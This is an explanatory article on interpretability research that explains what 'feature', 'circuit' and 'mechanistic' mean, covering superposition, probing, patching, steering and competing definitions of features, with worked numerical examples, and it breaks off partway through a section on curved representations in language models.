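# What "feature", "circuit" and "mechanistic" mean in interpretability research

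## What do interpretability researchers look at inside a neural network?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what goes on inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers choose the function's overall shape and a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Nobody specifies how the finished network should recognise a dog or complete a sentence. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

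Three of the field's most common words, "feature", "circuit" and "mechanistic", have no agreed definition. The reasons are easier to follow if you know what researchers look at, which is mostly long lists of numbers.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, while the outputs vary with the network's input. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation.

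Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of research, compares a network to a compiled computer program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). In this comparison, the weights are the program's binary code and the activations are its memory while it runs. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to work out which stretches of memory hold a single variable, and then what that variable stands for. An interpretability researcher has to do the same with activations.

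Nearly all language models are transformers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding its output. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

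Attention layers alternate with MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it copies from, and others determine what it copies. An MLP layer consists of neurons of the kind just described, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a model with fifty layers of each kind, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

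In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is a natural thing to inspect. The residual stream's individual numbers are not special in this way, because an engineer could rotate the whole stream, rotate the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore have to look for directions in the stream rather than individual numbers.

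### Directions, and what happens when they overlap

If a layer has only two neurons, its activation for a sentence might be (2, 1). A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, such as (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. This number measures how far the activation extends along the direction.

A second direction, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the first, and the same activation scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1 along it. If the network used the first direction for "this is French" and the second for "this is a question", the activation would represent a sentence that scores 2 on French and 1 on question. Either score could change without changing the other. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent properties this way, as directions that add together, with length giving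 the intensity of each property.

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third has to overlap with them. If three properties matter equally and turn up equally rarely, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. The readings then depend on how many of the properties occur at once (figures rounded):

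| Properties present | Activation | Reading along A | Reading along B | Reading along C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the readings along B and C are wrong, but they are negative, so a ReLU turns them into zero. When A and B are both present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. This distortion of one reading by another is called interference, and the triangle works well only if the properties seldom occur together.

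Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks represent many more properties than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. In high-dimensional spaces, these directions can overlap far less than those in the triangle. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*.

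In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce the effect. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial properties *x* into a shorter activation *h* = *Wx* and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). Each column of *W* is the direction for one property. They controlled how often each property was present and how important it was, meaning how heavily errors on it counted. When five properties were usually present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the properties were rare, the network stored extra ones, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. With five equally important properties, each present 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the networks did not store extra properties, because interference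 then always adds more error than storing another property removes.

These are toy models, and the experimenters called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The problem remains, though. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the corresponding interference between weights a central issue for explaining a model in general, not just one example at a time.

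### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Researchers found polysemantic neurons before they had toy models to explain them. For example, neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked whether these share some subtle quality. They generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared theme. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

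A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the French-and-question example shows. The two directions are at right angles and there is room for both, but the first neuron contributes 0.6 to one and 0.8 to the other, so it responds to both properties. Bereska and Gavves list this possibility and another, that random noise during training may spread one property over several neurons as a form of backup.

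A second case from InceptionV1 is better evidence because the network has a clean car neuron before it mixes cars with something else. This neuron responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The weights show that the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues conjecture that this saves neurons for more important work and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

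### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Researchers often train a linear probe to find a direction for a property they already have in mind. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input (for example, as French or not French), and fit a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The fitted weights are a direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

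With the other tools, researchers intervene in the network and observe what changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a reference value. For example, ablating the "French" direction from the activation (2, 1) means subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The French reading falls to 0 and the question reading stays at 1.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves one component's activation, and pastes it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component contributes to the difference between the two answers. The swap can't show how the model handles what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) counts patching among the field's foundational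 techniques, but its results depend on the experimental setup. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the choices that matter, including the pair of prompts, the size of the piece swapped and the measure of success.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the French reading from 2 to 5 and again leaves the question reading at 1. In the triangle, steering would have side effects, since each unit added along A lowers the readings on both B and C by half a unit. Much current work combines these tools. The 2026 survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* lists many papers that use a causal test to locate something in the residual stream and then steer it by adding vectors.

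### The vocabulary of "Zoom In"

*Zoom In* gave the field much of its language through three claims that Olah and colleagues called deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, often single neurons. The second is that weights join features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. The third, which they named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

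Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Images generated to activate one of these neurons contain curves, as do the photographs that activate it most. If an experimenter rotates such a photograph, the neuron's activation gradually falls and that of the next neuron in the family rises.

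*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, examined one member of the family, 3b:379, in detail. The neuron fires in 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, and tracing the response back through the previous layer suggested that it was responding to their curved edges. Co-author Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded. Strong responses corresponded well to curves, while weak responses, which are much more common, came from a mixture of images. When responses were weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. This is less than the name "curve detector" might suggest, though some of the remaining images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can also change the neurons' responses dramatically.

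Researchers can explain how curve detectors work, as well as what they respond to, because the weights behind them are legible. The detectors take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Between a simple detector and a full one with the same orientation, the weights form a small grid with positive values along the shape of a curve. Between detectors with opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. So the full detector fires when small pieces of curve line up into a longer one, and pieces that bend the wrong way inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version by hand on the same principle, and its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original. Researchers have put few later explanations of network behaviour through such a demanding test.

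Universality had the least support. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in three other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network) but called this evidence anecdotal. Bereska and Gavves later distinguished a strong version, in which the same features and circuits arise in every comparable network, from a weak version, in which networks reach similar solutions but may use different features and circuits. As of 2024, they found evidence only for the weak version.

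Researchers who use these terms disagree about whether a "feature" is a property of the input, a direction or other structure inside the network, or a variable in the network's computation. They also disagree about whether a "circuit" is made of neurons, attention heads, whole layers or the units that tools such as sparse autoencoders extract, and about which test it must pass. Some use "mechanistic" to describe a way of studying networks, while others use it to describe the community of people who do it.

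## What do researchers mean when they say "feature"?

In most of machine learning, a feature is an input variable. A program that estimates house prices might take in floor area, age and distance from the nearest station, and each of these is a feature. The list of values for one house is its feature vector. For decades engineers chose these variables by hand. Once neural networks could learn useful variables, people started calling the numbers in a hidden layer features as well.

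The older sense is still in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "input features" when they describe methods that score each pixel or word by its influence on the output, although their later formal definition puts features inside the network. "Feature vector" has also changed meaning. In the house example it meant the whole list, but Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use it for a direction that stands for a single feature, so that one activation is a weighted sum of many feature vectors.

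Wattenberg and Viégas also note that the literature has no consensus definition of "feature" and is too large to survey in an appendix. But most recent proposals respond in some way to one 2022 paper.

### The candidates in "Toy Models of Superposition"

In their work on toy networks, Elhage and colleagues wanted "feature" to cover everything they had seen neurons and directions respond to. Examples included curves, dog heads facing a particular way, famous people and emotions in image models, and the difference between singular and plural in language models. They found the word hard to define, so they considered three working definitions and raised a problem with each.

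The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage and colleagues replied that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. If a picture scores 3 for cat and 1 for car, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2, and the original scores can be recovered from those two numbers. Both pairs hold the same information, and all four numbers are functions of the input, so the definition gives no reason to prefer cat and car. Elhage and colleagues preferred them because the same properties turn up reliably in different models and seem to be basic units for reasoning about the data.

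A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. This fits every example listed above, but it may exclude too much. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. Elhage and colleagues wanted "feature" to cover such structures too.

"Toy Models of Superposition" prefers to define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Curves qualify because curve detectors keep appearing in good vision models. Cats and car fronts may also qualify, even though InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both, because a larger network might have a separate neuron for each.

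Elhage and colleagues called this definition "slightly circular". Researchers introduced features to explain what neurons respond to, but the definition identifies features by what neurons in a hypothetical network would respond to. The features also depend on what the network learned from. A network trained on chess games would dedicate neurons to different properties from one trained on photographs. The list of features might also keep growing as networks get bigger. A bigger network might have separate neurons for tabbies and Siamese cats, and a still bigger one might divide the tabbies. Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with this definition in mind but warned against settling on one too early. In a footnote, they cited a book by Lakatos to illustrate how important it can be to rethink definitions during research.

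The definition also shaped the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, who treated the artificial properties in their toy models as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. They made the properties up because nobody has a true list of features to check against. The experiments therefore show how a small network stores a ready-made list of features, but not whether photographs or sentences come with such a list.

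### Vehicle and content

All three definitions make a feature a property of the input. But Elhage and colleagues illustrate the one they prefer by writing that curve detectors occur reliably across vision models "and so are a feature". A curve detector is a part of the network that responds to curves in the picture, so it is not a property of the input.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, collected slips of this kind in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). He found that the best-known papers differ in where they usually locate features. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues mostly locate them inside the network, where early layers contain them and weights connect them. But when they deny that the cat-and-car neuron responds to "some subtle shared feature", they mean something in the photographs. Elhage and colleagues mostly locate features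 in the input, but occasionally inside the network.

Williams traces the confusion to two parts of any representation that philosophers keep separate, the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, and the content is the outside thing it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the land is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a neuron's activation or a direction, and the content might be a curve, a dog's head or fur.

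The distinction matters because a sentence about features can be controversial on one reading and almost trivial on the other. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2024 paper by Engels and colleagues titled "Not all language model features are linear". If "features" refers to vehicles, the title means that models represent some things with something other than single directions, which would be a serious problem for the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. If it refers to contents, the title means only that some properties are not weighted sums of the input's numbers, which hardly anyone disputes. For example, whether a photograph shows a dog is not a weighted sum of its pixels. Elhage and colleagues, who defend linear representation, write that features are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input", and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

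Engels and colleagues made the claim about vehicles. They later changed the end of the title to "one-dimensionally linear", which made the claim more precise but left "features" as ambiguous as before.

Counting features raises the same difficulty. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that multiplies the previous word's activation by a matrix *A* and adds the result to the current word's activation. If the network represents "toxic" with a direction *v*, a toxic current word shows up along *v* and a toxic previous word shows up along *Av*. A network that represents *m* properties would then have about 2*m* directions for a search to find. It would have *m* features if you count contents and about 2*m* if you count vehicles (unless you treat "this word is toxic" and "the last word was toxic" as different contents). Someone who removed only *v* to suppress toxic text would leave *Av* in place.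 Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features, and say it is an open question whether real networks behave like this.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the distinction between contents and vehicles to set out two lines of research. Questions about contents include whether language models represent causes and effects in the world or only facts about how words go together, and whether they represent anything about the person they are talking to. Questions about vehicles include which part of a model encodes the language of a text, and how the vehicles for objects and properties combine into a vehicle for a whole fact. Their rough description of a feature covers both contents and vehicles, since it involves a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model makes use of.

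Separating the two sides leaves open what connects them. Suppose a neuron responds to every cat in a test set and to nothing else. All those cats are also cat-shaped, so the evidence doesn't show whether the neuron represents "cat" or "cat-shaped thing". Testing it on a photograph of a cat-shaped cushion might help. But Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers still disagree about what determines the content of a representation in general, including how much depends on the inputs that trigger it and how much on the behaviour it produces.

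One reader of Williams's essay replied that interpretability has a more confusing ambiguity. Some researchers find features by looking for statistical patterns in the activations of one layer, and others find them by their effect on the network's whole computation. Both groups may use "feature" to mean a vehicle and still disagree about which vehicles exist. Like the information a successful probe detects, a pattern in the activations may have little effect on the output.

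### Would "latent" help?

Some researchers now use "feature" only for the property and call the internal unit a "latent". In its narrower use, a latent is one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The term lets researchers discuss a unit before deciding what it means. If they call a unit "the French feature", the claim that it responds to French text sounds true by definition, but the same claim about "latent 4,012" can be wrong.

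Recent papers only partly follow this proposal. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations, but list "dead features" and "feature duplication" among the problems of sparse autoencoders. A dead feature is a dictionary entry that never activates, so under the proposal it would be called a "dead latent". In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe dictionary elements as the dominant current meaning of "feature", which is close to the opposite of what the proposal recommends.

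"Latent" also has another meaning. Joshi and colleagues draw on causal representation learning, in which researchers try to recover the hidden factors behind a set of data, which they call latents. The latents behind a collection of reviews might be the topic and how pleased the reviewer was. These are contents, so across the two literatures "latent" refers to both contents and vehicles, which it was supposed to distinguish. And if the word covers only dictionary entries, there is still no short name for a neuron or a direction found with a probe. "Vehicle" covers all of these, but few people outside philosophy use it.

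### Three newer definitions

Wattenberg and Viégas offer the intuition in their appendix that a feature "represents a unit of data that is useful for future computations". They divide features into those related to the input ("apple"), intermediate processing ("food and hunger") and the output ("open mouth"). They borrow this division from nervous systems, which have sensory, internal and motor areas, but they expect that a single layer of a neural network may contain all three kinds of feature.

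If Wattenberg and Viégas are right, the content of a feature need not be a property of the input. For example, a direction might make a language model more likely to produce "Paris" as the next word. It would be active after "the capital of France is", and a researcher who looked only at inputs might label it "questions about France". Wattenberg and Viégas think mistakes like this are one reason features are hard to interpret. They also suggest that the same confusion could explain why the direction that best predicts a behaviour is sometimes poor at steering it. A probe may find an input feature that usually accompanies the behaviour rather than the output feature the behaviour depends on.

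The weak point of the definition is the word "useful", because information can be useful for a later computation without any later computation using it. Wattenberg and Viégas don't give a test for the difference, but they didn't need one, since their paper treats features as a mathematical abstraction.

Joshi and colleagues start from an inventory. In mechanistic interpretability, they find, "feature" may refer to:

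- an individual neuron;
- a direction, such that an activation's reading along it varies with some property;
- an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary;
- a component of a circuit, where the circuit's nodes are themselves features.

These are all vehicles. Joshi and colleagues describe each as an internal unit on which a researcher can intervene. The same object can also fit several of these descriptions, since a dictionary element has a direction and can be a node in a circuit. For their own argument, Joshi and colleagues use a simpler definition and call a feature "simply a subspace".

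A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, the line along (0.6, 0.8), which stood for "this is French", is a subspace. The line through (1.4, 0.2), which mixes "French" and "question" in equal parts, is one too. Elhage and colleagues rejected a definition because it admitted such mixtures, like "cat plus car", but Joshi and colleagues accept them on purpose. They think it takes further empirical evidence to show that a feature is interpretable or meaningful.

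This definition usefully prevents anyone from implying a conclusion just by calling something a feature. But readers then learn almost nothing from "we found a feature", because every layer has infinitely many subspaces. The interest lies entirely in what the researcher then shows about the particular subspace. A later section covers how Joshi and colleagues grade that evidence.

Barez and colleagues make the evidence for a feature part of its definition. A feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in the space of activations, and its activation must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression" of the concept. The structure can be curved, unlike a subspace. Their single-neuron example is a neuron for the concept "blue". It should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should move the model's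 output towards or away from blue things.

A probe direction that predicts French text perfectly fails this test if removing it changes nothing. A vector also fails if adding it changes the output but its natural activation has no relation to any concept. A structure that passes may not be the only one that represents its concept. For example, Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be one of several ways the model represents refusal.

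The survey doesn't use this definition consistently. It also says that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract "may be non-causal or illusory". Under its own definition, a non-causal feature isn't a feature, and neither is a dead one, which predicts and causes nothing. In those passages "feature" means a dictionary entry again. Papers that don't define the term are unlikely to use it more consistently than a survey that defines it carefully.

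| Definition | What a feature is | Does it have to make sense to people? | Does it have to affect the network's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | A property of the input | No | No |
| Property that people understand | A property of the input | Yes | No |
| Property with a neuron in a large enough network | A property of the input | No | Not stated |
| Wattenberg and Viégas | A representation of a unit of data | No | It has to be useful for later computation |
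| Joshi and colleagues | A subspace | No | No |
| Barez and colleagues | A geometric structure associated with a concept | Unclear | Yes |

### Red and blue, eggs and cubes

Two people can agree on a definition and still list different features for the same layer. A toy example from the online debate about the word shows how. A network looks at pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and has to name the type of object. Suppose that one layer computes two important numbers, redness and cubeness, which are each close to +1 or −1:

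| Object | Redness | Cubeness |
|---|---|---|
| Blue egg | −1 | −1 |
| Blue cube | −1 | 1 |
| Red egg | 1 | −1 |
| Red cube | 1 | 1 |

The next layer reads both numbers and picks the answer.

A researcher could list different numbers of features for this layer. Two seems the obvious number, but each type of object also has its own direction, from the origin to its corner of the square, so the researcher could list four features, with exactly one present in each picture. If the researcher has examined only twenty pictures, a list of twenty features, one per picture, works as well. It is even slightly more accurate, because the network also responds to minor clues (say, that furry objects are more often blue eggs), and a list with an entry for every picture captures the effect of the fur.

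Careful researchers can run into this too. Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few dictionary entries at a time. Describing a picture by its two properties takes two entries, while describing it by its type or as a single picture takes one. As its dictionary grows, an autoencoder might move from entries for the two properties to entries for the four types, and end up with one entry for each of the twenty pictures.

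One response is to call all three lists features and place them on a spectrum. At one end are memorised inputs, in the middle are groups of inputs the network treats alike, and at the other end are the variables the network computes with. Each kind has its uses. If a network behaves the same way for everything within a group, a tester can check a few inputs from each group instead of every input. Some knowledge, such as celebrities' birthdays, follows no compact rule, so a list of memorised items may be the right description of it. On this view, researchers should say which kind of feature they mean instead of arguing about which kind is real.

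This settles less than it seems to, because the three lists all fit the twenty pictures but imply different things about what would happen if something changed. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of a blue egg gives (1, −1), the activation of a red egg. The same addition turns a blue cube's activation into a red cube's. The two-property description predicts this, since (2, 0) is more redness. In the four-type description, swapping "blue egg" for "red egg" and swapping "blue cube" for "red cube" are separate operations, and it is a coincidence that they involve the same vector. The list of twenty pictures implies nothing about a picture that isn't on it.

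If training had put red cubes at (0, 3) instead of (1, 1), the step from blue cube to red cube would be (1, 2) and would no longer match the step for eggs. The four-type description would still be accurate, but "redness" would refer to two unrelated changes. An experimenter can tell which kind of network this is by adding vectors and checking its answers. With the spectrum, we don't need to argue about which list to call "features", but which lists still work when someone intervenes on the network or shows it a new picture remains a factual question. Causal abstraction, explained in a later section, is a formal way of asking it.

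Once several lists have passed such tests, the choice between them depends on the purpose. Williams and colleagues argue for this kind of pluralism. They object to talk of a network's "true" features, citing Bereska and Gavves among others as examples, and suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, the two properties are best for someone who wants to change an object's colour, and the four types may be enough for someone looking for errors. The list of twenty pictures describes those pictures but does badly on all three criteria.

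Elhage and colleagues observe that whether a representation is linear, meaning that its features are directions, depends on what you take the features to be. Anyone who presents a feature that isn't a direction therefore has to consider whether a different list of features, all of them directions, would describe the same layer equally well.

### Does a feature need a human name?

Researchers look for features to understand a network, and an explanation that nobody can follow doesn't help them. Barez and colleagues describe the methods of mechanistic interpretability as largely human-centric for this reason. Naming a feature also makes a claim about it easier to check. If someone claims that a direction means "French", others can test the claim by measuring the activations on French text. If the claim is only that the direction has some meaning within the network, it is hard to know what would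 count against it.

Researchers can also make a testable claim about a structure without naming what it represents. They can show which inputs activate it and what happens to the output when it changes, and other people can check both. Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. In the sentence before this formal definition, however, they say that they use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to "a human-interpretable concept", which seems to rule out AlphaFold's unknown chemistry even though the definition allows it.

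Vocabulary also changes. Joshi and colleagues expect researchers to find structure in models that people have no words for, and to have to coin new ones. They mention Schut and colleagues (2023), who took concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and used them to improve grandmasters' play. If a feature needed a name, a network could gain a feature when someone coined a word, even though its weights hadn't changed. That is a good reason to leave nameability out of the definition and treat it as a property that some features have.

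The opposite risk is that people who insist on names tend to supply them, whether or not they fit. Joshi and colleagues compare this with topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they contain. There, a plausible label can make an arbitrary cluster seem meaningful. Even "curve detector", one of the best-supported names in the field, fits only the neuron's strong responses well.

Some internal structures may not represent anything a researcher could name. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss the possibility that networks use arbitrary tags to keep track of things. In a story about two sisters, a model might attach one tag to the first sister and every fact about her, and another tag to the second. Each tag would indicate only that these facts go together. A researcher could describe what the tag does but wouldn't find a property of the input that it represents.

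*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), by lsgos, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, separates two ideas that often appear together. The first is that a network works entirely by manipulating basic variables, which it stores as overlapping directions. The second is that those variables make sense to people. The first could be true even if many of the variables correspond to nothing especially interpretable. One reader of the essay added that existing techniques probably can't distinguish this case from one in which the first idea is false. Either could explain why someone who searches a model for directions can't make sense of most of the results.

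## Must a feature be a single direction?

Elhage and colleagues wrote the linear representation hypothesis as a formula in "Toy Models of Superposition":

activation = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

Each *W* is a fixed direction for one property, and each *x* is a number that gives the strength of that property in the current input. In the French-and-question example, (2, 1) is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) plus 1 × (0.8, −0.6).

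The formula combines three claims. First, the contributions of different properties add together. Second, the length of a contribution gives its intensity, so tripling the French contribution makes a sentence more French, not German. Third, each property has one dimension, so a single number holds everything the layer represents about it. The third claim could be false even if the other two are true, because a network could add contributions together and still use a plane for some of them.

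People often assume a fourth claim, that later layers can recover each *x* with a dot product. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear accessibility and distinguish it from linear representation. In the triangle of overlapping directions, A and B together give exactly A + B, as the formula requires, but each dot product gives only half the correct value. If at most *k* of *m* properties occur at once, a number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough to store them, as long as the decoding can be non-linear. Linear decoding needs more neurons, but Garg and colleagues show that the number of properties can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

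An activation also isn't necessarily the sum of the properties that can be read off it. Suppose a layer represents a bear as (1, 1), with one unit of "big" along the first axis and one unit of "furry" along the second. If a researcher also lists "bear" as a feature with direction (1, 1), adding the contributions of all three features gives (2, 2), twice the real activation. A list of directions that probes have found may therefore include the same information more than once.

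### Linear without being one-dimensional

Olah, who had helped write the formula, called it confusing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal notes. He said it mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which comes down to addition and scaling. He proposed keeping the word "linear" for the second claim.

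A network could represent the day of the week in a plane, with the seven days evenly spaced around a circle. Monday is (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97), and so on round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). No single direction gives the day. Tuesday and Sunday, for instance, are both at 0.62 along the first axis. But the network can add the day's vector to the vectors for whatever else it represents, and tripling Tuesday's vector represents Tuesday more strongly, so by Olah's definition this is a linear representation of a two-dimensional feature.

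Olah calls the half-line through a point on such a shape a ray. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a probe for "Tuesday" still finds a direction, and adding that direction still pushes the model towards Tuesday. Evidence from probes and steering therefore supports addition and scaling, but does little to show that features are one-dimensional. No ray is special, though, and counting each one as a feature would put infinitely many features in one circle.

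A feature is non-linear in this sense if scaling the activation changes what it represents, or if two properties together produce something other than the sum of their contributions. For example, (1, 0) might mean "cat" and (3, 0) might mean "dog" in the same layer. Olah thought that researchers could adapt most of their work to multidimensional features with little change, but that a failure of linearity would send them "back to the drawing board", starting with how to think about weights. A weight matrix acts on each part of a sum separately, so a researcher can ask what a layer does to "French" without knowing everything else in the sentence.

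### The circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this in real models. To distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional features that share a plane, they call a multidimensional feature reducible if it is the sum of two features that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The square of red and blue eggs and cubes is reducible in the first way if colour and shape vary independently. A plane in which every input falls on one of two crossing lines is reducible in the second way. A circle is not reducible in either way, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points. Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers scored how reducible each candidate was.

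To find candidates, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and grouped latents with similar directions into clusters. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the shape the points made. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the points for days of the week and months of the year formed circles. The three GPT-2 clusters they had already picked by hand ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on the combined score. They don't know why they could interpret so few of the other high-scoring clusters.

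The models might contain a circle without using it, so Engels and colleagues gave them problems that a circle could help solve, such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months.

| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 right for the days and 12 for the months. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

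In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations on the word for the day or month. They moved the point to where another day should be and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as far as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also moved the point to places in the plane that no day occupies, and Mistral's preferred answer changed with the angle. The circle is therefore enough to drive the answer. But the averaging also removed any other copies of the day from the activation, and the intact model may use those as well.

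We could also describe seven points on a circle as seven separate features that never occur together. Olah suggested that continuity would count against this description, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tried something close to this on Mistral and found that the activations for "very early" on a given day lay towards the day before, and those for "very late" towards the day after.

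The circles contradict the claim that each property has one dimension, but they don't contradict addition or scaling. The GPT-2 shapes are more like cones because the activations vary in strength as well as angle, as you would expect if every point on a circle could shrink towards zero. The circles support the paper's first title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, only if "linear" means "a single direction". They are linear features in Olah's sense, so the first title was too strong.

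Even the new title relies on a decision about what counts as a feature. Someone who calls any meaningful direction a feature can describe the weekday circle as seven one-dimensional features and still accept every result in the paper. An objection to that description has to show that the circle is the better unit, and the evidence for this is the continuity between days and the way the model's answer follows the angle.

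### Curves, counts and colours

A manifold is a shape, such as a curve or a surface, that looks flat if you zoom in far enough. Circles are simple manifolds, and researchers have since studied more complicated ones in language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Because the model cannot see the page, it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

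A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Yet the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. The probe succeeds because the curve advances steadily in one direction while it bends in others, so the high R² doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

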